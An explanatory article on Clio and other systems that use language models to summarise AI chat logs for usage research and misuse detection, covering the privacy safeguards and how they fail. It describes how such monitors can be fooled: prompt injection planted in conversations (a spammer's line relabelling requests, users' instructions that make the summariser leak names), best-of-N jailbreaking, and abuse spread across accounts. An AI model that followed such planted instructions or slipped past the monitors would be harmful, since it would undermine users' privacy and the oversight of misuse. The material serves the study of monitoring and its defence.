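# Using AI models to monitor and summarise AI use: layered safeguards and how they fail

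## Why AI companies have models read and summarise their users' conversations

Companies that run AI assistants hold very large numbers of conversations with users. Several now have a language model read these conversations and write short summaries, which staff study instead of the originals to learn what people use the assistants for and to find those who misuse them. The best documented of these systems is Clio, which Anthropic built to study the use of its assistant Claude and described publicly in December 2024. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most of the research on it predates the change and uses the name Clio.

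A system that summarises users' conversations handles private material, so its designers add safeguards. They instruct the model to leave out identifying details, and they hide groups that are too small, check the output before anyone reads it and limit who may see what. None of these safeguards works perfectly, and how much protection they give together is still an open question.

### Too much to read, and too private

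By mid-2025, people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At ten seconds per message, one person could read 2,880 messages in an eight-hour day, so reading a single day's messages would take almost 870,000 people.

Volume is one obstacle to human review, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes two others. The work would be repetitive and sometimes distressing, and users confide personal and business information to these assistants. In the paper, a model scored 5,000 conversations with Claude for identifying information and judged about a tenth of them to contain private information. "Private" here covers anything that could single out a person, a small group or a particular organisation, so a request for a jingle that names the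 user's start-up counts. The score does not reflect how sensitive the subject is, so the one-in-ten figure leaves out some conversations that users would want to keep from strangers.

### What a message-by-message filter misses

Companies already used safety classifiers to look for misuse automatically. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, and a safety classifier typically scores each message or exchange by how harmful it looks. This is fast and takes little compute. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), written after Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a desktop computer, describes two gaps in this approach.

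Classifiers that check one request at a time can miss harm that appears only across many requests. Suppose a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing a web page, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The request is the same in both cases, so no classifier that sees only that request can tell them apart. Combining the scores afterwards does not help much, because ten thousand scores near zero still average near zero.

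*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's post announcing the system, describes a network of automated accounts that the company found in late September of that year. The accounts used similar prompts to produce spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. The coordination across accounts broke the company's rules, although no individual conversation did. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a 2026 Anthropic policy page, gives another example, "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through.

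OpenAI similarly argued in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company cannot catch these patterns by analysing each interaction and then discarding it at once, because somebody has to store the data long enough to compare it across time and accounts.

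The other gap is harms that nobody thought to list. Developers train classifiers on examples of known misuse, and the classifiers do poorly on kinds that the examples leave out. People could look for missed misuse in the conversations that a classifier passes as harmless, but they would mostly be reading innocent users' conversations. A summarising model can follow a broader instruction. Sumers and colleagues gave theirs a list of harms and told it to flag plainly harmful use outside the list as well. It flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

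Companies that use summaries still need classifiers. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

### From conversation to cluster

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, usually a random one. Staff can narrow it first by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. A conversation published by Tamkin and colleagues illustrates the next steps. It comes from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chats that researchers collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models. The user asked for a social media caption for a short video about why local small businesses should use video marketing.

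The system first extracts facets. A facet is a question that the system answers about every conversation, or the answer itself. A simple program can count facets such as the number of turns. For the rest, a model reads the whole conversation and writes an answer of at most two sentences, under instructions to omit identifying details. For the facet covering the user's overall request, the model wrote that this user wanted a caption for a reel about "the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses". This answer leaves out the user's spelling mistake and the word "local". It also replaces "video marketing" with the broader "digital marketing", which is slightly wrong.

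Clio then embeds each summary, which means turning it into a list of numbers. A small, openly available model produces 768 numbers per summary, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The model has learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a request for a caption about a bakery's new cake would land near the video caption even if the two summaries shared few words. Because Clio embeds the summary and not the conversation itself, the facet question determines what counts as similar. If the question had been about the user's style of prompting, the same conversation would have had different neighbours.

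Clio then groups the points with k-means clustering, a standard method from the mid-twentieth century. An analyst picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until little changes. In effect it searches for the grouping that makes the following sum small:

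Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for conversation i, c(i) is the cluster it belongs to, and μ is that cluster's centre, so the sum is the total of the squared distances between the points and their centres. The algorithm may not find the smallest possible sum, and the result depends on where the centres start.

K-means always returns k groups, whether or not the data fall into k natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum, but found that the method worked surprisingly well. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that each conversation goes into exactly one cluster, although roughly a tenth of conversations in Claude's consumer app covered several topics as of May 2026. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would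 help coordinated abusers work out how much traffic they could send before it formed its own cluster.

After Clio drops the clusters that are too small, a stronger model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words for each remaining cluster. The model receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart. The caption request ended up in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which no longer mentions the small businesses or the video.

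A large run yields thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions and groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. A model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to one category and then renames the categories to fit the clusters assigned to them. Clio is designed to reduce the number of clusters by the same factor at each level. For example, a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top would have 100 in the middle.

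The caption cluster was grouped under "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", which was itself grouped under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs". The last name suits the original user well, but it would suit someone who wanted a caption for a holiday photograph much less. Everyone in the caption cluster still counts as a business marketer at the top level, so grouping can add meaning to a conversation as well as remove it.

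The analyst then sees a map or tree of these names, with a description and size for each cluster. Selecting a cluster shows how its conversations break down by other facets, such as how many were in Spanish.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that all this would cost only $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Extracting the facet accounts for $45 of that. They assumed that Claude 3 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, would do this for conversations of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a prompt of 300 tokens and an answer of 100. Describing the clusters with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $3.75, and building the hierarchy costs six cents. The estimate omits the final privacy check, which should add little because it covers only cluster names and descriptions. Longer conversations add far more. Sumers and colleagues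 dealt with computer-use interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and reading one of 200,000 tokens at Haiku's 2024 price would cost five cents, a hundred times the average in the estimate.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic uses this system for two purposes, with different protections. One is research into aggregate usage, which is done with every privacy layer on. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The teams saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. This protects users but makes mistakes hard to catch, because nobody can open the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has sorted them into misleading categories.

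A safety run looks for people who break the rules. For these runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, lets a small number of authorised staff see the results, and can trace them to accounts. Without these changes, a lone offender would never appear, because the system hides small groups. To study one account closely, Anthropic's safety staff use a separate method, hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises single interactions and then summarises those summaries.

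Other companies have built comparable systems. OpenAI studied ChatGPT use with automated tools that categorised messages, and is developing Private Safety Processing to find misuse across interactions. Microsoft drew topics and intents from summaries of 37.5 million Copilot conversations for *It's About Time* (2025). Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* presents Urania, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one conversation can affect the output. When companies promise that no employee reads the data, software still does. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 commentary on the two companies' plans for business customers, stresses this distinction between human and automated access.

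### Where a safeguard can sit

Tamkin and colleagues call their approach "defense in depth", a security engineering term for using several safeguards in sequence, so that a later one may catch what an earlier one misses. They concede that no single layer can guarantee privacy. A research run has room for a safeguard at almost every step.

| Point in the process | Safeguard in Clio |
|---|---|
| Choosing conversations | Published studies leave out business customers |
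| Extracting facets | Instruction to omit identifying details |
| Forming clusters | Minimum number of accounts and conversations |
| Describing clusters | A second instruction to omit private information |
| Before display | A model auditor removes clusters that reveal too much |
| Before release to outside researchers | Staff read every cluster name and description (since 2026) |
| Throughout | Restricted access to the raw conversations |

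If two layers each miss one identifying detail in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, but only if their misses are unrelated. There is reason to doubt this in Clio, because so many of its layers are language models. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such pipelines, counts four models in the system, one each to extract the facets, embed them, summarise the clusters and audit the result. Anthropic's Claude models fill three of those roles. A detail that one Claude model fails to recognise as identifying may get past the next for the same reason, and Tamkin and colleagues list such correlated failures among the remaining risks.

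People can also make a model fail deliberately. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single text, and they do not reliably distinguish the two. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by putting instructions in the material for the model to follow. A spammer might end each request with a line telling any later reader to record it as homework help. An outsider might also plant a conversation written to influence the pipeline's output about other people. Sumers and colleagues withheld the exact wording of their summariser's prompt to make attacks on it harder. For research runs, Anthropic has instead published Clio's prompts, and its 2026 threat model assumes an adversary who knows how the method works.

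## Telling a model to leave out identifying details

Clio's first safeguard, instructed extraction, is a few lines of text telling the model that extracts facets to leave identifying details out of its answers. Every later step works on these answers, not the conversations, so the later layers only have to deal with identifying details that the model failed to omit.

### Four ways to take a person out of a text

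Suppose a user writes that she is Priya Nair, a 47-year-old dentist in Whitby, and that she has lupus. She asks for an email that tells her patients she will be working shorter hours and ends with her mobile number.

Pattern-based redaction looks for strings with a recognisable form. A mobile number is a run of digits of known length, so a short program can find it and blank it out. Names and towns have no fixed form, so redaction tools often use a small model trained to tag people and places. Everything else stays in Priya's own words, including her age, job and illness.

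Rewriting a message in general terms keeps its meaning but makes the details less specific. Priya, for example, is described as a health worker in the north of England, in her forties, with a long-term illness.

Instructed extraction discards most of a message because the model writes only what the question calls for. Suppose Priya gives her name and mentions her lupus while requesting an email to tell patients about her reduced working hours. If the model is asked what the user wanted, it might answer that she wanted an email telling patients about reduced working hours. The instruction removes her name, and her illness drops out because the answer does not need it. If Priya had asked whether she could go on practising with lupus, the illness would have been part of her request, and an accurate answer would have mentioned it.

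With fixed labels, the model chooses from a list written in advance, so all that remains of Priya's message is a label such as "work email".

### Clio's extraction prompt

Tamkin and colleagues published the whole prompt that they used in 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku. The conversation comes first and the instructions after it. The question sits in a slot, so the same surrounding text serves every open-ended facet. For the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", the main instructions are:

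- be descriptive, and assume neither good nor bad faith;
- include no personally identifiable information, "like names, locations, phone numbers", email addresses "and so on";
- include no proper nouns;
- answer in English, in at most two sentences.

The prompt then gives three sample answers. They describe a user who wanted help with trigonometry, one who wanted advice on a broken dishwasher, and one who wanted instructions for making anthrax, which the assistant refused to give. After these examples, the prompt repeats the ban on proper nouns.

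The ban on proper nouns can catch details that the ban on personal information misses, because spotting a proper noun takes less judgement than deciding whether a detail is personal. It also rules out many harmless details, such as the names of programming languages and video games.

Anthropic also writes the first words of the model's answer. A language model continues the text it is given, so a developer can begin a reply and let the model finish it. The prewritten text opens with "Sure, the privacy-preserving answer to the question", and for the request facet it also includes the start of a sentence about what the user wanted. The model only has to complete that sentence, and the reply already appears to agree to protect the user's privacy. This leaves little room for a refusal or a long preamble.

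The prompts include privacy instructions only when the answer is open-ended. Tamkin and colleagues left these instructions out when they had the model score how concerning a conversation was from 1 to 5, since a single digit can't include a name.

The same prompt also instructs the model not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive topics, because "specificity around potentially harmful conversations is necessary for effective monitoring". The model therefore has to describe precisely what happened without identifying who was involved. This is easy in the anthrax example, because the danger has nothing to do with the user's name.

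Leaving out identifying details can hide misuse that targets a particular person. If a hundred accounts ask for false stories about the same election candidate, a model that follows its instructions will describe the target only as "a political candidate". People reading the summaries then can't see that the requests share a target, and that shared target is the best sign of an organised campaign. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations.

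Asking the model to be specific also encourages it to name the illness, the drug or the crime. Instructed extraction is supposed to prevent these details from being linked to the person, but it does not make the conversation less sensitive.

The published examples suggest that the model follows the rules only loosely. The prompt bans proper nouns twice, but three of the six summaries of WildChat conversations that Tamkin and colleagues printed contain them: England, Minecraft and Jailbreak, a game on the platform Roblox. The model left out "Roblox" but kept "Jailbreak". None of these words exposes anybody, and a summary of a Minecraft question would be less useful without "Minecraft".

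### What the instruction achieved in 2024

To measure the effect, Tamkin and colleagues had a model auditor score text from 1 to 5 before and after extraction. They counted scores of 1 and 2 as private. About 10% of the original conversations scored that low, but only about 1.5% of the summaries did.

The paper's privacy appendix gives the size of this test as 5,000 conversations, but its table of experimental runs lists 25,000 for the same benchmark, collected between 8 and 14 November 2024. If the smaller figure is correct, about 500 conversations contained private information and about 75 summaries still did. Even at that size, random variation would change the 1.5% figure by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the discrepancy matters little for the result.

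The drop is large, but it is unclear how much of it the privacy instruction caused, because a two-sentence answer has less room for personal details than a long conversation. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run the same prompt without that instruction and compare the summaries, and the paper reports no such test.

The scale is also more lenient than the prompt. One of its examples, a request for an email inviting the user's family to visit "Springfield, Ohio", scores an acceptable 3 because it narrows the user down only to several thousand people. A summary that named the town would therefore pass the test despite breaking the instruction.

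Clio's main study of how people used Claude covered a million conversations. At the same 1.5% rate, about 15,000 of their summaries would have contained identifying information. Analysts do not see individual summaries in a research run, but protecting those users depends on the later layers.

### What survives in medical conversations

*CLIOPATRA* tests Clio's prompt on harder material. The researchers drew ages, genders, symptoms and diseases from a set of synthetic patient records covering 47 diseases, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each combination into a realistic message. In one, the writer's 47-year-old father has a history of lung cancer and is now struggling to breathe. The researchers ran the prompt on 100 such messages with small models from four families, including Claude 3 Haiku, and counted how often each kind of detail remained in the summaries. Later in the paper, they attack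 the system with planted conversations, but this test involved no attack.

| Model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |

With only 100 messages, a gap of a few points between two models could be chance. The gap between 2% and 44% for age is far too wide to be chance, and both models were given the same instruction. A company that replaces its extraction model cannot assume the new one will leave out the same details, so it has to measure again.

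The two results are compatible, although these figures look much worse than 1.5%. Every message in this test contained personal details, whereas about nine in ten conversations in Anthropic's sample contained nothing the auditor counted as private. This test also used a stricter standard. It counted any mention of the disease, but a summary that mentioned a man with lung cancer would probably pass on Anthropic's scale because that description fits a great many people.

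It is also debatable whether the models disobeyed, because the prompt names four kinds of personal information, and age, gender and disease are not among them. *CLIOPATRA* answers that the list ends with "and so on", and that Anthropic's paper promises privacy in a much broader sense. This is a good argument for leaving out gender, which the reader of a summary seldom needs, but a weaker one for leaving out disease, because the reader learns very little about what the user wanted if the summary of a medical question omits the condition.

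### Why ordinary facts identify people in combination

Apart from her name and her phone number, no single fact in Priya's message identifies her. Several of them together probably do. As a rough illustration, take a country of 60 million people in which one person in 150 is a 47-year-old woman, one in 1,500 is a dentist and one in 1,000 has lupus. If these facts are independent of one another, the number of people who can be expected to match all of them is

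N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 60,000,000 × 1/150 × 1/1,500 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.27

where N is the population and each p is the share of people for whom one fact is true. The expected number is below one, so if such a woman exists, she is probably the only one. Real facts are not independent (lupus, for instance, mostly affects women), but the correction would not change the conclusion much. And the calculation has not yet used Whitby.

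A summary could state all of this without any name, place or proper noun. The extraction model cannot easily notice the problem, because it reads one conversation at a time and has no information about how many other people share the combination. The prompt has no instruction to consider this either. It lists kinds of detail to leave out, and none of Priya's remaining facts falls under them.

Using less specific details helps a great deal. "In her forties" covers about ten times as many women as "47", and "health worker" might cover fifty times as many people as "dentist". With both changes, the expected number rises from 0.27 to more than 130. However, the summary becomes too vague to help somebody who wants to know what dentists ask about.

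A colleague who already knows Priya's age and job could recognise her in a summary that a stranger would find anonymous, and would then learn that she has lupus. The attacker in *CLIOPATRA* also starts with some knowledge of a person (their age, gender and at least one symptom) and wants to find out their disease.

### Names that models fail to recognise

The prompt forbids names outright, but a model can only leave out a name if it recognises it as one. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, using more than 12,000 real names that are easy to mistake for something else. Each is one letter away from a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, "Canad" resembles "Canada", and "Adomite" resembles the mineral adamite.

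The researchers put the names into short texts that could be about a person or a thing, such as "I recently read about Adomite", followed by a remark that "the subject" has a reputation for being deceptive. They then asked 12 language models to find the personal information. Most of the models found nearly all of a set of 200 common American first names, but the models found only 59% to 87% of the ambiguous names. Flair, an older and much smaller tool built for tagging names, found 83% of the ambiguous names, so the large models had no clear advantage over conventional redaction on this task.

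In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku with Clio's extraction prompt to summarise conversations in which a user asked an assistant to paraphrase one of the texts. In a second version, the user also asked the assistant to keep the name intact, "even if it looks like a typo". The table shows how often the name appeared in the summary.

| Names resembling | Plain request | Request to keep the name intact |
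|---|---|---|
| Places | 7.24% | 29.75% |
| Organisations | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| Syndromes | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Minerals | 11.31% | 35.42% |
| Bacteria | 1.03% | 24.93% |
| Average of the five groups | 3.92% | 18.20% |
| Common first names, for comparison | 7.60% | 7.58% |

The second version works like a prompt injection, although the user means no harm. Pham and colleagues call this "benign prompt injection". The request is meant for the assistant, but the extraction model also processes it and sometimes follows it. The rate for ambiguous names more than quadruples, while the rate for common names does not change.

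*CLIOPATRA* contains a similar case. In 100 invented requests for an app, the user insisted that a company name and an API key (a code that works like a password for an online service) appear exactly as written. The key still appeared in 56 of the summaries. Pattern-based redaction is good at finding random 24-character strings like this one, so each method can catch details that the other misses.

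The differences between the groups probably reflect the wording of the prompt, which bans all proper nouns. A model will therefore still leave out a name it takes for a company, but it has no reason to leave out one it takes for a mineral. This does not explain why common names leaked. According to Pham and colleagues, most of those that leaked were also the names of places or organisations, such as Austin and Virginia. The prompt forbids locations as well as people's names, so the model should have left them out whichever way it read them.

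The averages give each of the five groups equal weight, although the groups range from 589 names to 5,245. Weighting every name equally gives rates of about 1.8% and 8.4%. Without the request to keep the name intact, the ambiguous names leaked less often than the common ones, so the experiment is better evidence about stray instructions than about unusual names.

The texts were also designed to be difficult. When 204 volunteers classified a selection of the names that models often got wrong, they recognised only 66% as names of people. Real conversations usually offer more context than two vague sentences, so none of these rates is an estimate of how often Clio lets a name through.

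Newer models are better at finding ambiguous names. In results added after the paper's acceptance, two Gemini 3.0 models found 92% to 93% of them with no false alarms. Adding a hint about unusual names and one worked example to the prompt raised the score of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 95%, although a company could only write such a hint if it already knew about the weakness. Tamkin and colleagues said in 2024 that they planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, so its extraction model may well recognise names better by now. The added results do not cover whether newer models are also less likely to obey a request meant for somebody else.

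### Labels instead of sentences

A company can avoid many of these problems by having the model assign labels instead of writing sentences. OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming did this in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, according to Tech Digest. *CLIOPATRA* describes the design. A model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information from the conversations. Five classifiers then assign labels from fixed lists, the longest with 333 entries, and OpenAI publishes only results aggregated over 100 users.

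If ordinary software rejects any answer that is not on a list of allowed labels, the classifier's output cannot contain a name, a diagnosis or an API key, as a sentence could. If a user's stray instruction confuses the classifier, the resulting wrong label makes the statistics less accurate but reveals nothing that the user typed.

Labels still carry some information about a person. One choice from 333 options conveys at most log₂ 333 ≈ 8.4 bits, far too little to encode a ten-digit phone number, which takes about 33 bits. But five labels from lists of that length could together convey up to 42 bits, and 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. OpenAI's labels convey less, since most of the lists are presumably shorter and the labels overlap in meaning. Even so, a combination of labels could identify someone, as with Priya's age, job and illness, and *CLIOPATRA* warns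 that a rare conversation could stand out in this way. Publishing only totals over many users is meant to prevent this.

Fixed labels also make it easy to compare periods. Tech Digest reports that people were looking for information in 24% of ChatGPT conversations in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Clio's clusters are less suited to this because each run creates new ones.

A fixed list of categories covers only what its author thought of. Clio found a cluster of people using Claude as the Dungeon Master of a tabletop role-playing game, and nobody had to suggest the category beforehand. In a more serious case, Anthropic caught a network of spam accounts in 2024. A classifier with fixed labels might have filed each of the network's requests under marketing or writing, where they would have gone unnoticed among millions of honest ones.

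*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Filters first remove personal information, and a model then summarises only the aspects of each conversation needed for later classification. The system discards the full text, groups similar summaries, drops any group with fewer than 10 users and summarises each remaining group as a whole. Finally, a model matches the groups to official American lists of occupations, work tasks and everyday activities.

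Free text therefore exists only in the middle of the process. If a detail slips into the summary of one conversation, it may still be left out of the summary of the group, and the final list of occupations has no place for it. The filters at the start are supposed to remove health information, but they evidently leave enough for a model to recognise a medical conversation, since Iscenko and colleagues could still report how often people consulted the AI about medical, legal, financial and government matters outside office hours.

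The official occupational classification dates from 2018, so a job that has appeared since then can only be recorded under an older job's name. Iscenko and colleagues include how to detect entirely new, AI-enabled kinds of work among their open questions.

Microsoft's system reports free-text clusters as well as fixed labels. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Their methods build on those of the company's 2025 usage report. Software first removes names, contact details, and identity and bank account numbers. A model then writes a short English summary of the topic and intent without reproducing the user's words.

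Scrubbing names before summarising prevents the model from repeating them, but Tamkin and colleagues describe no such step in Clio. The rule about the user's words protects less than it may seem to. A summary could turn "my 47-year-old dad has lung cancer" into "a man in his late forties with a pulmonary tumour", which reveals nearly all of the facts while repeating hardly any of the user's words.

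Microsoft wants to keep some of those facts. A second classifier assigns each conversation to one of 12 intents, written in advance by the company's clinicians, and records whom the question is about and any symptoms or conditions the user mentioned. *CLIOPATRA* counts a surviving symptom as a leak, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues collect symptoms as data. Anyone testing how well a system removes private details therefore has to decide first which details it should keep.

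A model then sorts the conversations within each intent into named clusters, which add detail that the 12 labels leave out. The largest label, general health information and education, covers just over 40% of conversations. Its two biggest clusters are about how specific treatments work and about the causes and symptoms of diseases. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suspect that many of these users were asking on their own behalf, although the label sounds impersonal. The clusters also show that the labels overlap, so counting by label alone would underestimate medical paperwork and insurance. Each has its own label, but help with paperwork also makes up 11.5% of the conversations under "Healthcare Navigation & Access to Care", and questions about insurance coverage make up another 6.7%.

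## Minimum group sizes before anything is shown

In a research run, people can see a Clio cluster only if it meets the aggregation threshold, a minimum number of accounts and conversations. The reasoning is that a description covering many people reveals little about any one of them.

Anthropic rarely publishes its minimums. In a help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, it promises only that each insight will represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of the jobs people use Claude for, required each task to appear in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, according to a footnote. Google's usage study set its minimum at 10 users and OpenAI's at 100, so companies doing similar work have minimums that differ by up to a factor of twenty.

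### Why the threshold counts accounts

If the only requirement is a minimum of 15 conversations, a novelist who starts a new conversation for each chapter could fill a cluster alone, and its description would describe one unpublished book. Also requiring at least five accounts rules this out, but 11 conversations from the novelist and one each from four other people would still meet both minimums, and almost three quarters of the cluster would be about the book. A cap on each account's share of the cluster would prevent this.

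The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. Someone with five email addresses can open five accounts, and an outsider can fill a cluster with planted conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude, so one account could stand for many people. Undercounting people in this way makes researchers lose some data but does not endanger anyone's privacy.

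### k-anonymity and why clusters lack it

Database researchers have formalised the idea of hiding people in a group. In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees released the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives without their names. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and matching it to those records by postcode, birth date and gender. Six people on the list shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode, so his medical records could be identified.

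Sweeney calls a set of columns that someone could match to outside information a quasi-identifier. Let RT be the released table, QI its quasi-identifier, and RT[QI] the table cut down to those columns with duplicate rows kept. RT satisfies k-anonymity if and only if every sequence of values in RT[QI] occurs there at least k times. In symbols, for every row t in RT,

|{u ∈ RT : u[QI] = t[QI]}| ≥ k

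One of Sweeney's examples is a table of patients with k = 2, meaning that every combination of race, birth year, gender and first four postcode digits occurs at least twice. Someone who looks up a black woman born in 1965 finds two matching rows and cannot tell which is hers.

The definition assumes that each row is a different person and that the data holder can list the quasi-identifier. Neither is true of conversations. One person may have hundreds, and almost any sentence in them could contain something that somebody else already knows. Priya's patients know she is a dentist, and her sister may know about the lupus. Tamkin and colleagues accept that k-anonymity is difficult to apply to rich text and rely on measurement instead.

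Clio's clusters also differ from the groups in Sweeney's table, where the shared values are true of every row in the group. The members of a cluster are only similar to one another, and a model writes the description from a mixture of their summaries, so the description can include a detail that is true of only one member. For example, forty people might ask how to announce shorter working hours, and the description might add "including a dentist with lupus". If Clio replaced each conversation with the name of its cluster, the resulting list would still technically meet the definition, because every name would occur many times.

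### Large groups that still give people away

A table that satisfies k-anonymity can still reveal sensitive information. In Sweeney's example, both black women born in 1965 have hypertension, so anyone who knows that a particular woman is one of the two learns her diagnosis without working out which row is hers. Sweeney says that k-anonymity protects against matching with outside data and that other inferences may still be possible.

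Clio's clusters are nearly always like this, because clustering is meant to collect conversations about the same thing. If 500 people ask how to hide a gambling debt from a spouse, knowing that someone is in the cluster reveals their secret, and a minimum group size of 5,000 would not change that. These people are protected because nobody outside can tell who they are. Clio publishes no list of members, and it usually works from a random sample, so even someone who knows that a friend uses Claude cannot tell whether the friend's conversation was included.

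In its 2026 threat model, Anthropic counts narrowing a cluster down to a small set of real candidates as a privacy harm, but not discovering that some Claude users are job hunting, since this is true of millions of people. How small the set must be depends on the subject. Twenty possible people are less of a concern if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a relationship.

Minimum group sizes protect small communities less reliably. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include anything that identifies a 100-person village or a 15-person business. Yet five employees of such a business, with three conversations each about the same unreleased product, would exactly meet the minimum from the 2025 footnote, which doesn't account for their shared employer. Anthropic removed much of this risk from its 2024 results and the outside teams' 2026 studies by leaving out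 business customers, but employees also use personal accounts for work. Other studies include businesses; for example, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million transcripts from the interface through which businesses deploy Claude.

Random sampling also helps here. If a run takes one conversation in a hundred, the firm would need about 1,500 conversations about its product before 15 could be expected in the sample. Sampling stops helping when staff first narrow the data to a rare subject and then take nearly every match. A minimum guarantees that a community can't fill a cluster on its own only when the minimum is larger than the community. For example, 15 people with one account each can't meet a minimum of 16 accounts on their own.

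### Working out the hidden numbers

Clio also breaks clusters down by other facets, and readers can use the published numbers to work out ones that Anthropic withholds. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The figure for high frustration is missing because it fell below the minimum. Since the categories cover every conversation, exactly one conversation must have shown high frustration.

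Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, group or organisation. That is reasonable for frustration, because the reader learns only that one unknown person was annoyed. It would be much less reasonable if the missing category were "mentions self-harm" and the cluster described a recognisable congregation.

Rounding gives some protection in larger clusters. If the same two percentages were rounded figures for 10,000 conversations, the missing category could contain between zero and about 200 of them. Statistical offices often hide a second category too. If Anthropic also withheld the figure for medium frustration in the original example, a reader would know only that 30 conversations were medium or high.

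Anthropic does something similar in the data files it releases with its economic research. According to its *Data Documentation*, which covers conversations from November 2025, the label "not_classified" combines conversations filtered out for privacy with those the model could not classify. This works well when the label covers several hidden categories. But if a question has only two possible answers and one is published, readers can work out that the other group is no larger than the "not_classified" total.

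Groups shrink quickly when conversations are divided by several facets at once. For example, dividing 3,000 conversations about one kind of task by three purposes (work, coursework and personal) and five styles of working with the model gives 15 groups, averaging 200 conversations each. Dividing those groups among 20 countries gives 300 groups, averaging 10 each. Anthropic therefore applies its minimum number of users to intersections of facets as well as to whole clusters.

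Minimum group sizes matter more now that usage is published by location. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Clio did not support analysis by location, and listed this among its protections against misuse. A year later, Appel and colleagues broke usage down by more than 150 countries and by US state. Because regions add up to a country, a reader can subtract the published regions from the country's total to find how much activity the hidden ones had. The documentation lists minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region, but Anthropic applies them at a later processing step, not to the raw file. They were probably meant more to keep the estimates reliable than to protect users.

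Separate releases can also expose individuals when combined. Sweeney shows two versions of one medical table, each satisfying k-anonymity with k = 2. One has exact birth years but vague postcodes for some patients, and the other has exact postcodes but vague birth years. Matching them by medical complaint restores both details and makes some patients unique. Anthropic responds that each of its studies draws its own random sample from its own period, so there are no common records to match. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time.

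### A test with planted strings

Few experiments have tested a minimum group size on conversation summaries. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 short synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and unusual phrases in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations with k-means, as Clio does, but compared them by distinctive words rather than meaning. It then summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. A planted string counted as leaked if it appeared verbatim in a summary.

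| | No defences | Minimum of 25 and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters published | 54 | 32 |
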